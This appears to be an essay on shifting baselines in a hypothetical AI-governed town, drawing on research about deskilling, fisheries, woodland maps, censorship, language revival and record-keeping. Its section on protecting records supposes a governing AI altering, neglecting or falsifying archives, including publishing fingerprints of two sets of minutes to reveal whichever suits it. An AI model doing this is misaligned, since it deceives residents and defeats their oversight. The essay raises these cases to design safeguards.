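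The larger loss of skill can be the harder one to notice. For example, an experienced doctor might once have scored 80 on a test of unaided skill and now score 50, while a trainee who has always had AI scores 30. Asked whether they had got worse, the doctor would say yes, if she is honest and has noticed, and the trainee would truthfully say no. To find the trainee's loss, someone would have to give the trainee the test that earlier trainees took at the same stage and compare the marks. This is feasible for skills, provided the old tests and marks still exist. Someone would also have to argue that the skill is worth having, since few people regret never learning to use a slide rule. For reading scans, the argument would be that a hospital wants some doctors who can manage when the AI is down or wrong.

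Never-skilled people would not notice gains either. Rhonda's 60% and 80% are not measurements, but they compare a before with an after. Someone who had used a chatbot since childhood could not make that comparison, and would be as unlikely to feel grateful for the chatbot as to feel diminished by it. The happiness of today's enthusiasts may therefore be specific to people who switched as adults. Neither that happiness nor their misgivings are a guide to how their grandchildren will feel.

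Beacock and colleagues divide the sense of being capable into five kinds. Structural agency, the ability to deal with and shape institutions and other complex systems, is especially relevant to the town, and it is where people reported the fewest gains. Those who did report some described gains such as understanding a son's autism well enough to judge whether a clinician was any good. Many felt helpless about what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," said Elsa, a German actor and writer.

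So the same person can feel more in control of her own life while having no control over the larger change. A town resident whose AI finds her son the right school place, fills in the forms and explains the rules would probably tell a pollster that she had plenty of say. She would be describing a real benefit, but the poll would be measuring her success in getting what she wanted from a system that she and her neighbours no longer direct.

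The participants who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives, with little money, little family support or several jobs. It would be unfair to tell them that they had been better off before. Some of them may have had no time for committees under the old arrangements, and so may never have had what other people mourned losing.

All of this evidence comes from what 51 committed users reported about themselves over about three months. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable now may not lead to lasting ability or power. They did not test what the participants could do without AI.

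### Starting from a different childhood

AI also affects what people take to be a mind. No earlier generation had to decide whether a machine that talks fluently has one. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, suggest that chatbots are unsettling people's ideas about minds, evidence and authority, sometimes badly. Even a family that has never used a chatbot may hear about voice scams and faked videos, see advertisements for AI companions, and begin to wonder what counts as a person or as proof.

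Pollak and colleagues propose that the effect may depend on when someone was born. Older adults grew up with a fairly firm distinction between people and machines, while younger ones have known talking software since they were small. A young person who comes to think that an AI may be sentient therefore has less to revise than an older person, who may find the same conclusion more disturbing. Some surveys suggest that younger people are readier to attribute sentience to AI, and that older people use AI less and are more uncertain or afraid. But nobody has yet tested whether the young revise their ideas more comfortably, which Pollak and colleagues present as a hypothesis requiring research.

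According to the paper, in many reported cases of delusions linked to AI, the person was past early adulthood, when psychotic illnesses typically begin. This may be because chatbots became available to people of every age at once, so it doesn't necessarily support the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, it matters for shifting baseline syndrome mainly because discomfort makes people ask questions. An older woman who is alarmed to find herself apologizing to a chatbot may talk about it with her friends and make some of them think, but her granddaughter would not feel that alarm. Similarly, if the first generation in a town to hand decisions to an AI found it strange and the second found it ordinary, the second would lack the discomfort that prompts questions.

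The granddaughter would not necessarily be wrong. Nobody knows for certain whether any AI system has a mind, and her readiness to consider the possibility may be an improvement on her grandmother's firm distinction. What people take for granted can change without the loss of anything valuable, as it did with smoking indoors.

A survey comparing old and young people today could not settle the matter, because it could not separate the effects of age from those of generation. Teenagers who are relaxed about today's technology may be alarmed by a later one when they are old. The research on birds and fish has the same weakness.

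### Why the direct evidence does not exist yet

No study could yet have followed children raised with AI into adulthood. ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass public, came out in November 2022, and a child who was six then will not be an adult until about 2034. To learn what these children could do and what they expected at each age, researchers will need to measure them as they grow up. They may also have trouble finding a comparison group, because chatbots reached schools in many countries at about the same time. Families that keep their children away from AI are likely to differ from other families in many other ways, more than Chinese pupils born a year apart differed from each other.

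The chatbots that people use today do not govern anybody. If Valerie stopped using hers, she would lose only her long lunches, and Travis could go back to doing sums in his head. Their buses would still run, and their votes would count as before. A resident of the town who deleted every AI application she owned would still be sending her child to the school that the AI had chosen. She did not choose that arrangement, whereas all 51 people in the diary study chose their AI tools, and people who choose a tool and keep it tend to be those who like it.

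## Whether records of earlier values can restore the reference

Suppose the founding record survives intact and a resident of the town's fifth cohort reads it. She may learn that residents once ran the school, voted on the budget and argued for hours about bus routes, and not want to do any of it herself. Or she may wish that residents still did these things, and even call a meeting, but not know how to run it as the founders would have.

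A record might restore knowledge of the earlier state, the ability to care about it, or the practice itself, and evidence that it restores one doesn't show that it restores the others. The evidence is strongest for knowledge, and much of it comes from marine research.

### Oysters that nobody missed

Flat oysters used to form reefs along the coast of South Australia. In *Loss of an ecological baseline through the eradication of oyster reefs*, Alleway and Connell (2015) used historical records to reconstruct the commercial oyster catch in southern Australia. Because the coastal towns were fairly new, the researchers could trace the reefs' collapse over the course of the fishery. The reefs had disappeared from more than 1,500 km of coast, and hardly anyone remembered that they had existed.

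Knowing about the reefs also gave people a possible cause for a problem they already had. Oysters filter water, and in the University of Adelaide's *Oyster ecosystems a huge loss for South Australia* Connell suggested that losing them may have added to water quality problems along the coast. Officials who had never heard of the reefs could not have considered that explanation. Similarly, if neighbours in the town trusted each other less than they used to, nobody might think to ask whether the empty meetings had something to do with it.

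Australian law took longer to change than the science. The Nature Conservancy's *The Hidden History of Australian Oyster Reefs* (2018) reports that by 2018 the organization was collecting used shells from restaurants in Geelong to build new reefs, but the law still did not protect shellfish reefs as ecological communities. Gillies, a researcher whose work the article describes, did not blame the government. He said the country had lost the reefs more than 50 years earlier, "outside of the living memory of most people".

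In Europe, historical evidence has changed the definition of an oyster reef. Overfishing had wiped out native oysters in some places as early as 1703, long before scientists began to sample the seabed. Scientists later defined a reef by what they could still find, often a small patch with more than five oysters per square metre. Native Oyster Network's *Redefining the Baseline* (2026) calls that threshold a shifted baseline and presents an assessment, with new definitions, that classes the reefs as Collapsed.

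A surveyor who found a small patch with six oysters per square metre could have reported it as a reef under the old definition, but would probably have to report it as a remnant under a definition based on the historical reefs. A definition can hide a loss in the town too. If officials called a town self-governing when it held at least four public meetings a year, because towns now manage that many, the town would pass every year. Minutes showing forty binding votes in the founders' last year would give the officials a reason to change the test.

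### Snapper in the newspapers

Pauly complained that many fisheries scientists dismiss old accounts as anecdotal. In *Nineteenth century narratives reveal historic catch rates for Australian snapper (Pagrus auratus)*, Thurstan, Campbell and Pandolfi (2014) treated such accounts as data. They compiled information about snapper fishing in Queensland from newspapers, popular books, government reports and an official survey of 1910. According to Towers, writing for The Fish Site, they used thousands of newspaper articles dating back to 1870. Recreational fishers in the nineteenth century regularly caught hundreds of snapper, often within a few hours. The number of fish caught per hour has since fallen by almost 90%.

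A story can serve as a measurement if it includes enough detail. Suppose a newspaper reported that ten men fished for five hours and came home with 400 snapper. That is eight fish per man per hour, which a scientist can compare with the catch from a boat today. A report that said only that the fishing was splendid would not allow this comparison.

Editors had reasons to prefer good days, so the early catch rate may be too high. But they would have had to exaggerate the usual catch nearly tenfold to account for the whole decline. The fall in catch rates may also understate the fall in snapper, because equipment has improved. Someone who fishes with modern electronics and catches as much per hour as his great-grandfather did is probably fishing a poorer stock.

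When Thurstan studied the Noosa Estuary, also in Queensland, she found that newspapers were the most consistent source for the past century, often more consistent than government data. The Nature Conservancy's *Fish Tales* (2017) reports that she identified more than 900 records there.

In a University of Queensland release (2014), the researchers described the snapper history as one more piece of the puzzle for the fishery's managers. Thurstan, Buckley and Pandolfi (2016), in *Using commercial and recreational fisher knowledge to reconstruct historical catch rates*, reconstructed past catch rates for snapper, Spanish mackerel and coral trout for use in future stock assessments, the official estimates of how many fish are left. Managers would then see the history in the ordinary course of their work, though they would not be obliged to set a lower catch limit.

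The town's minutes would be easier to use than old newspapers in one respect, because they cover dull meetings as well as dramatic ones. But they are much less help in showing why anyone wanted to run the school.

### Maps of old woods

Hearing about an earlier state might still change what people want now. *The impacts of knowledge of the past on preferences for future landscape* (Hanley, Ready and colleagues, 2008) tested this in two British national parks. In summer 2005, interviewers questioned 502 people in the Lake District, in north-west England, and 504 in the Trossachs, in central Scotland. Half were residents and half were visitors. The interviewers told them that the park authority had to choose a woodland policy for the next 20 years, and asked whether they would rather fell some trees, plant more, or leave things as they were.

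In the Trossachs, a quarter of the people first saw a map of the woods from a military survey of the 1750s, a quarter saw an Ordnance Survey map from about 1890, a quarter saw both, and the rest saw neither. The interviewers also read out descriptions of the old woods, with their oak, birch and hazel. These are the shares that would choose no change or more planting, estimated with the researchers' statistical model:

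| Map shown | Residents: no change | Residents: plant more | Visitors: no change | Visitors: plant more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 44% | 21% | 66% |
| 1750s | 18% | 58% | 16% | 77% |
| About 1890 | 10% | 52% | 10% | 77% |
| Both | 20% | 58% | 18% | 76% |

The map from about 1890 halved support for leaving the woods alone. Seeing either map raised support for planting, by 8 to 14 percentage points among residents and by about 10 among visitors. But residents who saw both maps were almost as likely to want no change as those who saw neither. The researchers suggest that people may have found the older map harder to interpret. That might explain why it had less effect by itself, but not why it seems to have cancelled most of the newer map's effect.

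Hanley and colleagues conclude that people who learn that a landscape used to be different become less attached to keeping it as it is. This does not show that they cared about the old woods. Nobody asked them whether they wanted the Trossachs of 1890 back. Native broadleaved trees matched the old descriptions, but they had also become more popular over the previous few decades, so someone who chose planting may have wanted to restore the past or just to improve the present.

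In the Lake District, interviewers read out travellers' impressions instead of showing maps. Daniel Defoe, who visited in 1722, called part of the area "barren and frightful". Fifty years later the naturalist Thomas Pennant thought the scenery around one of its lakes "extremely noble". Among residents who heard neither passage, 43% preferred no change, compared with 35% to 39% of those who heard one or both. These differences were not statistically significant in a joint test. The script printed in the paper also told people that woods and forest covered about a third of the park, while the paper itself puts the figure at 12%, so some residents may have compared the past with an inaccurate account of the present.

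The interviewers then asked how much people would pay, through local taxes or parking charges, for the change they preferred. The historical information made no significant difference to the amounts, though the groups were too small to reveal much. The map changed which option people chose a few minutes later, but nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week or would hold if people actually had to pay.

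Even so, the town might benefit from an effect like this. Residents who saw a list of everything the founders voted on might stop seeing the present arrangement as the only possible one. Some would then ask for a vote on the school, others would ask the AI to do something new, and most would probably do neither.

### The lake that stopped freezing

How a decline is presented can also affect how serious people think it is. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with chilly winters and skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze in each of those years. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time.

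People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more than the temperature group thought it had. The difference in the main rating persisted when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph, and when they used records from five real lakes.

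A follow-up experiment suggested a reason. When asked whether the pattern clearly changed at some point, 73% of people shown a lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those shown a temperature graph. But the chance of a freeze had fallen steadily. People seem to have seen a run of frozen winters followed by a run of mostly unfrozen ones and concluded that something had happened in between. On a temperature graph, the same slow drift looks more like ordinary variation between winters. A statistical model designed to find sudden changes also wrongly detected one, so careless reading can't be the only cause.

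The town could use the same method. Suppose the chance that a residents' vote settled the school budget fell steadily from 90% to 10% over 80 years. A chart of yes and no answers would start with nearly all yeses and end with nearly all noes. A young resident would probably think she saw the moment when the town lost control of its school, though there was no such moment. She would be right that a great deal had changed but wrong about how it happened, and she might waste years looking for the person responsible.

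Whoever chooses the question also strongly influences the result. "Did the residents' vote settle the school budget?" would produce a chart with a striking change, while "Did the town hold a meeting?" would get a yes every year. Two honest archivists could therefore give the same generation opposite impressions.

Liu and colleagues measured what people thought immediately after seeing a graph. They leave to later research whether such graphs lead anyone to act, and whether people would be slower to get used to a lake that had stopped freezing than to a slightly warmer winter. A high impact rating may also mean only that someone believes the change was large, whether they miss skating or are glad of the warmth.

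### News that students did not look for

In these experiments researchers showed people the map or graph, but people usually have to seek out an archive themselves. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied what people do when information becomes available but they have to look for it. In December 2015 they gave students at two Beijing universities 18 months of free access to a tool that gets round China's blocks on foreign websites and normally cost $25 a month. They left out students who already used such a tool.

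Among the students who received only free access to the anti-censorship tool, 55% activated it. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming subscription at the same time and in the same way activated it within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the anti-censorship tool hardly used it. Fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news, and that number did not grow over the following months.

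If the town's residents behaved the same way and 1,000 of them could use the founding record, about 550 would sign up, 400 would keep using it and at most 20 would regularly read about how the town used to govern itself. The other users might look up unrelated things, such as old football results. With so few people reading about past government, the weight the young give the record in the arithmetic model would be close to zero.

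Chen and Yang also encouraged a random group of the students to read foreign news. For two months, newsletters told these students about blocked news sites and pointed out that such sites often reported sensitive events differently, but the students did not read the sites. For the next two months, the newsletters included four quizzes that each paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find each answer in a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and they began to read once they could earn up to $10.

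The encouraged students kept reading after the quizzes stopped. Counting those who never switched the tool on, they averaged 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than students who had only the free access. That is not much, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. By then they knew more about censored events, were more pessimistic about the economy and were more sceptical of the government. Chen and Yang think that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news until they tried it.

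Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want freer information should think about demand as well as supply, and said, "We need to tell people where to look." But the students had already received newsletters showing them where to look, and the newsletters by themselves had no visible effect. They may have helped later, when there was money to earn. An archive can't restore the reference if nobody wants to open it, and advertising it may not be enough to make people want to.

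The town also could not rely on a few keen readers to inform everyone else. If a student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small for knowledge to spread through the whole student body when only a few people read. But if every student received both the access and the encouragement, enough would read to inform the rest.

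The comparison with an archive is imperfect, mainly because news is about the present. Students who had taken the quizzes read much more when something happened that Chinese outlets did not cover. In the week of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies, their reading was more than double its usual level. A founding record contains nothing new, but somebody could publish old entries when they bear on a current decision. In the week the AI proposes to replace the bridge, for example, they could publish the minutes of the night residents fought over it. A teacher could also ask a class to find out how the vote went, which would take a few minutes, like the students' quizzes.

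The students also stood to gain from learning about an economy and a government that would affect their careers. Town residents who are content with both might need a larger prize, or might take the money and forget what they read.

### Science from charred pages

A resident who had read the record and wanted the old meetings back would still have to hold one. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opened *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about how badly such a revival can go. In the story, which Simões translates into Portuguese in *MacIntyre (DV:13-15)*, the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists. A Know-Nothing political movement takes power, ends science teaching, and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists.

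Later, people try to bring science back, but they have mostly forgotten what it was. They have accounts of experiments without the theories that explained them, instruments that nobody knows how to use, and half-chapters and single pages, some of them charred. They call their work with these remains physics, chemistry and biology, and almost nobody realizes that it isn't science. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, while knowing little about either. Children learn what is left of the periodic table by heart and recite some of Euclid's theorems like spells.

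MacIntyre thought that modern people use moral language in much the same way, having kept words such as "ought" but lost the setting that gave them meaning. Philosophers who disagree with him about morality can still accept that the story describes a real danger. The people in it would pass most tests of whether they had recovered science, because they use the right words consistently and in the right relation to each other. MacIntyre points out that a philosopher who analysed their current language would find nothing wrong.

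The town's revivers could do the same. They might learn from the minutes that someone proposes a motion, someone else seconds it, and the chair calls a vote. They fill the 400 seats in the hall and follow the procedure, but the AI mends the same roads it would have mended without the vote. The minutes of that evening could look exactly like the founders', so a visitor who read only the two sets of minutes would think the practice had returned.

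But a meeting can be judged by a simpler test than the one MacIntyre's philosophers apply, namely whether the outcome depends on what people say. Residents could find out by voting for something the AI had advised against and seeing whether it happened. MacIntyre's pseudo-scientists also had more ways of catching their mistakes than his story allows. Anyone who misremembered a reaction from a charred page could mix the chemicals and see what they did. Over some generations, people who took results seriously might rediscover chemistry, and sooner with the scraps than without them. If the town's residents really decided which road to mend first and chose badly, they would drive over potholes all winter, as long as the AI left them unrepaired, and might argue better the next year.

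### A language from a Bible

At least one community has used documents to bring back something as difficult as a language after everyone who spoke it had died. Wôpanâak, or Wampanoag, is an Algonquian language of south-eastern Massachusetts. English colonists dispossessed its speakers, many of whom died, and schools taught their children only in English. According to Constantine (2026), in *Language Reclamation Four Case Studies*, by the 1990s nobody had spoken the language since the 1860s. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began a project to revive it.

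The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) reports that Baird had no fluent speakers to interview and no recordings, so nobody knew how the language sounded. But there were plenty of documents, and Cultural Survival reports that Baird, who earned a master's degree in linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used them to work out grammar patterns and compile vocabulary lists. The documents included a Bible translation that missionaries had made to convert the Wampanoag. By 2020 more than 100 people spoke the language with varying fluency and children could attend an immersion school, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe reclaims its language*.

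This is strong evidence that a practice can return after more than a century out of use, and it counts against the most pessimistic reading of MacIntyre's story. It also suggests that people who make a record are poor judges of what will be useful in it. One of the missionaries' main tools for changing the Wampanoag way of life later helped the Wampanoag recover part of it, though the missionaries were not trying to preserve the language. Whoever compiles the town's founding record might leave out the school committee's arguments about lunch money, even though they could be the best evidence of how the founders settled disputes.

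Documents supplied most of the language's words and grammar, but living people helped to supply some of what nobody had written down. ROTEL's *Revitalization of Indigenous Languages*, part of an open textbook, adds that Baird worked with speakers of related Algonquian languages. Spelling shows only roughly how people pronounced a word, especially when English writers first devised the spelling. If related languages differ in regular ways, a linguist who hears a word in one of them can make a good guess at how it sounded in another.

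The learners also already knew how to use a language. They had spoken English all their lives, taken turns in conversation and heard parents teach small children to speak. MacIntyre's revivers had no such background in science, because they had lost the training and habits that make people scientists at all. An old Bible would not have been enough to revive the language if the learners had never held a conversation.

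The Wampanoag also wanted their language back before they could read it. MIT Technology Review's *Saving a Language* (2008) reports that in 1992 Baird began to have visions of people who seemed to be her ancestors, speaking words she couldn't follow. She realized what the language was when she passed a road sign for Sippewisset, a village on Cape Cod. The Wampanoag also had an old prophecy that the language would go away and come back. They had kept caring about it for generations while knowledge of it faded, so when someone learned to read the documents, a community was waiting to use them.

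The town would be in the opposite position. Its founding record would hold exact knowledge of what was lost, but nobody would mind the loss. Baird went looking for the old Bible because she already cared about the language, so the Wampanoag case doesn't show that documents can make people want something they have never missed.

### What the town could recover

The town could recover the formal parts of its practice from good records. These would show who could vote, how many people had to attend, which decisions were binding and how residents could overturn one. Like the oyster and snapper records, they would also show what had been lost, here by recording what residents used to decide and how much that had shrunk. The fifth cohort could then write a constitution for its meetings in a weekend. The AI would have to honour it, because otherwise the meetings would have the founders' rules but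 no power.

Minutes leave out most of what made the meetings work. "After discussion, the motion was carried by 41 votes to 38" may summarize two hours of argument without showing how the chair knew when to let it run, or what she said to the 38. Film would preserve much more, and a careful founding record should include some, along with interviews in which the founders explain what they were doing. But people don't usually learn to chair an angry meeting by watching someone else do it. Film also couldn't get them used to sharing a lift with people who had outvoted them the day before, which they would have to learn by losing votes.

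For these skills, the town would need people who still practise them, though not necessarily people who ran the old town meetings. Speakers of related languages helped Baird, and the town may still have related practices. The choir that uses the hall on Thursdays has to agree on what to sing, and although someone probably always dislikes the choice, they all come back the next week. A football club that elects its captain, or a family that settles its holidays by argument, practises something similar. If residents also hand those decisions to the AI because it suggests a good programme and a fair rota, the town would lose its equivalent of the speakers who helped Baird, which may matter more to a later revival than losing a few boxes of minutes.

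The slow decline gives the town one advantage over the Wampanoag. If the practice loses a fifth of its strength each generation, about a third remains after five generations and about a tenth after ten. The fifth generation would still meet to settle something, perhaps the hall's heating or the date of the fair, and somebody would still know how to chair the meeting. They could start by taking back one decision slightly larger than the ones they already make, such as which road to mend first, and use the minutes to see how the founders went about it. The tenth generation would have much less experience to build on and would need more help from the records. If the practice had stopped completely, residents would have to start from the documents and the choir.

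## Keeping records and other references out of the AI's control

The documents that helped the Wampanoag were on paper, and anyone who doubted a translation could check the original. The town's residents would probably reach the founding record through the AI, which would store the files, find the right one, modernize its wording and summarize it. People would want all of these services, but each is another point at which the record could be lost or distorted.

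### Decay, alteration, replacement and neglect

Files decay if nobody looks after them. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, sampled almost a million web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had copied between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023 a quarter of the pages no longer existed, including 38% of those from 2013. Most of the missing pages had been on websites that still worked, so somebody had usually removed a single page. Among government sites, those of cities had the highest rate of broken links. The study did not check whether the content of surviving pages had changed. An AI that made proper backups would probably be much better than the web at preventing decay.

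Alteration is harder to notice than deletion because the file is still there. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who saw unedited images reported an average of 2.3 false memories out of a possible 12. Those who saw versions edited with AI reported 3.8, and those who saw AI videos made from the edited versions reported 4.6. The edited images also made people more confident in their false memories. These participants had at least seen the originals, but someone born after the town's meetings lost their importance would have no memory of her own to compare with an altered film of one.

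An AI could also alter the record while trying to preserve it. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026), a review of how computers read printed and handwritten documents, cites a test in which an AI model transcribed Russian manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries. Insertions of characters from the wrong period made up 59% of its errors. Such mistakes look authentic, so a reader is unlikely to catch them. If the town clerk wrote that the meeting "resolved" to mend Mill Road and the AI transcribed the word as "discussed", the transcript would lose the evidence that residents made the decision.

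A new reference work can replace the records it draws on. In October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as an alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that its articles were much longer than Wikipedia's but largely derived from them. The rewriting was concentrated on Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors class as unreliable. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 matched pairs of heavily revised articles and found that academic sources made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia in 69% of them. In a second set of 200 pairs on core topics, collected in September 2026, the figure was 88%.

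These studies measured sources and wording, so they don't show how many of the articles are wrong. Wikipedia is not a neutral standard for comparison either. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that both encyclopedias mostly frame political topics from the left, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. People can now edit Grokipedia too, and *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found signs that its editors are partly a different group from Wikipedia's, though the study covered only a short period. For now a reader can compare the two encyclopedias, which she couldn't do if the AI wrote the town's only history.

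Records can be neglected without any change to the archive. Suppose the AI ranks files by how often residents open them. The founders' minutes start near the bottom, hardly anyone scrolls that far, and the next year they rank lower still. Chatbots may have a similar effect without any ranking. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that language models tend to repeat the views that dominate their training data, which can push minority views aside and suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. As the Beijing students showed, people often leave even free and uncensored information unread, so residents could forget the old minutes if the AI just never mentioned them.

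Andrew Hoskins, who studies memory and media, thinks generative AI changes the past more deeply than any of these failures. In *AI and memory* (2024), he accepts that people have always reconstructed the past when they remember it, but argues that AI now produces a past nobody experienced, and that AI agents can go on remaking it "beyond human consent and control". He also warns that having an archive is very different from being able to find, understand and use what is in it.

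One of Hoskins's examples is Yoshiko Kajimoto, who survived the atomic bombing of Hiroshima at 14. When she was 91, the Japanese broadcaster NHK spent five days recording her answers to 900 questions. Museum visitors can choose from 99 questions and hear her recorded reply, as if in conversation. Her family worried about who might use the recordings later, and NHK appears to own them, rather than Kajimoto. Hoskins reports that Japanese institutions are hesitant to let generative AI compose new answers for survivors.

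Hoskins argues from cases like this one and does not measure how far AI has changed what people remember. He expects some good from it, such as helping people recover lost memories. But the hesitation in Japan points to a difference between replaying an answer, which anyone can check against the original recording, and composing a new one, which has no original. An AI that let the town's children chat with a simulated founder might interest them in the meetings more than any minutes could, but they would still need the minutes to find out whether she ever said the words the AI gave her.

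### Fingerprints with a date

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. One common function always produces 64 characters. LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes* explains that changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. It describes GAMI, a spin-off from the Munich university that wants to protect digital historical material this way. The original never has to leave the archive, so the town could fingerprint private interviews without publishing them.

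Suppose the founders' record holds 10,000 files. On the day the AI takes over, a clerk computes a fingerprint for each file, puts the fingerprints in a list and computes the fingerprint of the list. She publishes that final 64-character fingerprint in several newspapers. Fifty years later, a resident who has the files, the list and an old newspaper can repeat the calculation. If the results match, the files are the same ones that existed when the newspaper came out. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, so nobody could realistically find a different file that fits.

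The method can't show that a file is accurate. If the secretary wrote down 41 votes to 38 when the count was the other way round, the fingerprint will still match. The method also can't show that the record is complete, because the list would expose a missing file but not a meeting that nobody minuted. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that anyone has read the file, or that the AI's summary of it is fair.

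An AI could also cheat by writing two sets of minutes, publishing the fingerprints of both, and later revealing whichever set suited it. Fingerprints look like random characters, so readers couldn't tell that two of them covered the same meeting. Printing one fingerprint for the whole record, together with the number of files, makes this trick much harder. A hash function that is safe today may not be safe against the computers of the next century, so the town would also have to fingerprint the files again with a better function before the old one fails, and publish the result.

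Timestamping records is cheap, but somebody has to do it. According to *timestamping through the Singularity*, the idea dates from 1991, and the Internet Archive has so far been unwilling to take part. The essay's author began alone, with the small index files that several large online libraries use to distribute their collections. In the comments under *time stamping an urgent neglected ai safety measure*, one person estimates that such a service would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, while another thinks it would need at least one full-time engineer, at $130,000 to $250,000. According to the same discussion, a large company's signature shows when a message existed only if people trust the company not to sign a false history. Thousands of printed newspapers in private attics are safer, because nobody can change them all.

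### Copies in other hands

A fingerprint can reveal that a file has changed, but restoring the file takes an intact copy. Suppose five custodians each hold the record, and each has a 10% chance of having its copy altered over a generation. If the alterations are independent, the chance that at least three copies are altered is just under 1%, so residents who trusted the version held by most custodians would seldom be misled. With a fingerprint, they would need only one intact copy, because they could recognize it, and the chance that all five are altered is 1 in 100,000.

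Giving copies of a record to five custodians protects it well only if the custodians are independent. If all five let the governing AI convert their files to a new format, one error in the conversion could spoil every copy. The chance of losing the record would then be roughly the chance of that single error. The custodians should therefore have little in common. A university abroad, a church, a trade union and a few families who keep boxes in the loft would be a better set than five departments of the town hall. They should also keep the original files after any conversion, since even a perfect conversion changes a file's digital fingerprint.

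Chapekis and colleagues could count vanished pages only because Common Crawl, which did not run the websites, had recorded that the pages existed. That is a good argument for separate custodians, but custodians can also refuse access. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes collecting old Polish texts in the summer of 2026, when the Polish National Library's server refused Kocur's program access to its machine-readable text. The library holds the best newspapers and magazines of the period, and all of them are missing from his collection. A custodian of the town's record should have a duty to let residents read it as well as to keep the AI out.

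### Asking the same questions every year

Records from the founders show what they valued, but the town also needs comparable evidence from later cohorts. The General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972, on subjects such as abortion and same-sex relationships. With a survey like this, researchers can compare today's 20-year-olds with those of thirty years ago, which none of the research on birds and fish could do. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory, because each cohort's answers are recorded at the time and kept.

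Repeating the same survey question over time has a weakness, because its words can change meaning. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe research finding that the word "race" shifted between biological, analytical and social meanings in British scientific writing over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A survey that used the word throughout would have seemed to track one attitude while measuring several. Language models can help detect these shifts. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues trained models on text from particular periods so that later usage could not contaminate them, and found them useful for tracing how meanings change.

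One remedy is to ask about events instead of feelings. Answers to "In the past year, did you vote on how the town would spend its money?" can be compared across generations more reliably than answers to "Do you have enough say?" Another is to have everyone rate the same imaginary case. Suppose the founders give their own town 8 out of 10 for having a say, and give 5 to an invented town where residents vote once a year on the budget and an AI decides the rest. Sixty years later, residents also give their own town 8, but they give the invented town 10. The invented town hasn't changed, so their standard has fallen. A poll about only their own town would not have shown this.

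If a word becomes so dated that the town must replace it, the town can give half the respondents the old wording and half the new wording in the same year, and measure how much the change affects the answers. But the survey cannot recover past answers to questions the founders never thought to ask. And if the governing AI chooses the questions, phones the residents and adds up the answers, the survey is not independent of the AI.

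### Models trained only on old text

A historical language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Göttlich and colleagues argue that no instruction, such as telling a chatbot to answer like someone from 1913, can fully remove what a model has learned about later events. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed. Their project, Ranke-4B, therefore trains models from scratch on texts from before particular dates.

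In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe building another one, TypewriterLM. They collected about 54 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913, removed library stamps, web addresses and other later additions, and trained the model to predict the next token. A model trained this way can continue a text but isn't much good at answering questions. Training it on modern example answers would bring in modern language and attitudes, so the researchers allowed an example answer only if its words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

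Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie, the largest of these models they know of, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They also trained a model with the same design on the modern web. Talkie did about as well as the modern model on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on most tests. It could write very simple computer programs when given examples to copy, although its sources predate digital computers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in conversation it describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

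Their knowledge of their own period is patchy. Luo and colleagues tested several models on historical events that a modern model could identify. For events before its cutoff, talkie gave the right year and some other correct information 34.5% of the time, while the better version of TypewriterLM did so only 6.2% of the time. These models are unreliable sources of facts. They may do better on ordinary attitudes, which appear throughout the sources, but that is harder to test.

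Later text easily gets into collections of old text. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced their own model's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that a library catalogue had dated by its first volume. Kocur found 13 scans from the Internet Archive's collection of modern books for lending among his old Polish texts, and the catalogue's dates had flagged none of them. Searching for modern words also produces false alarms. "Stalin" turned out to be a surname in the press of 1914, and an encyclopedia's apparent mention of 1989 was really 1289, misread by the scanning software.

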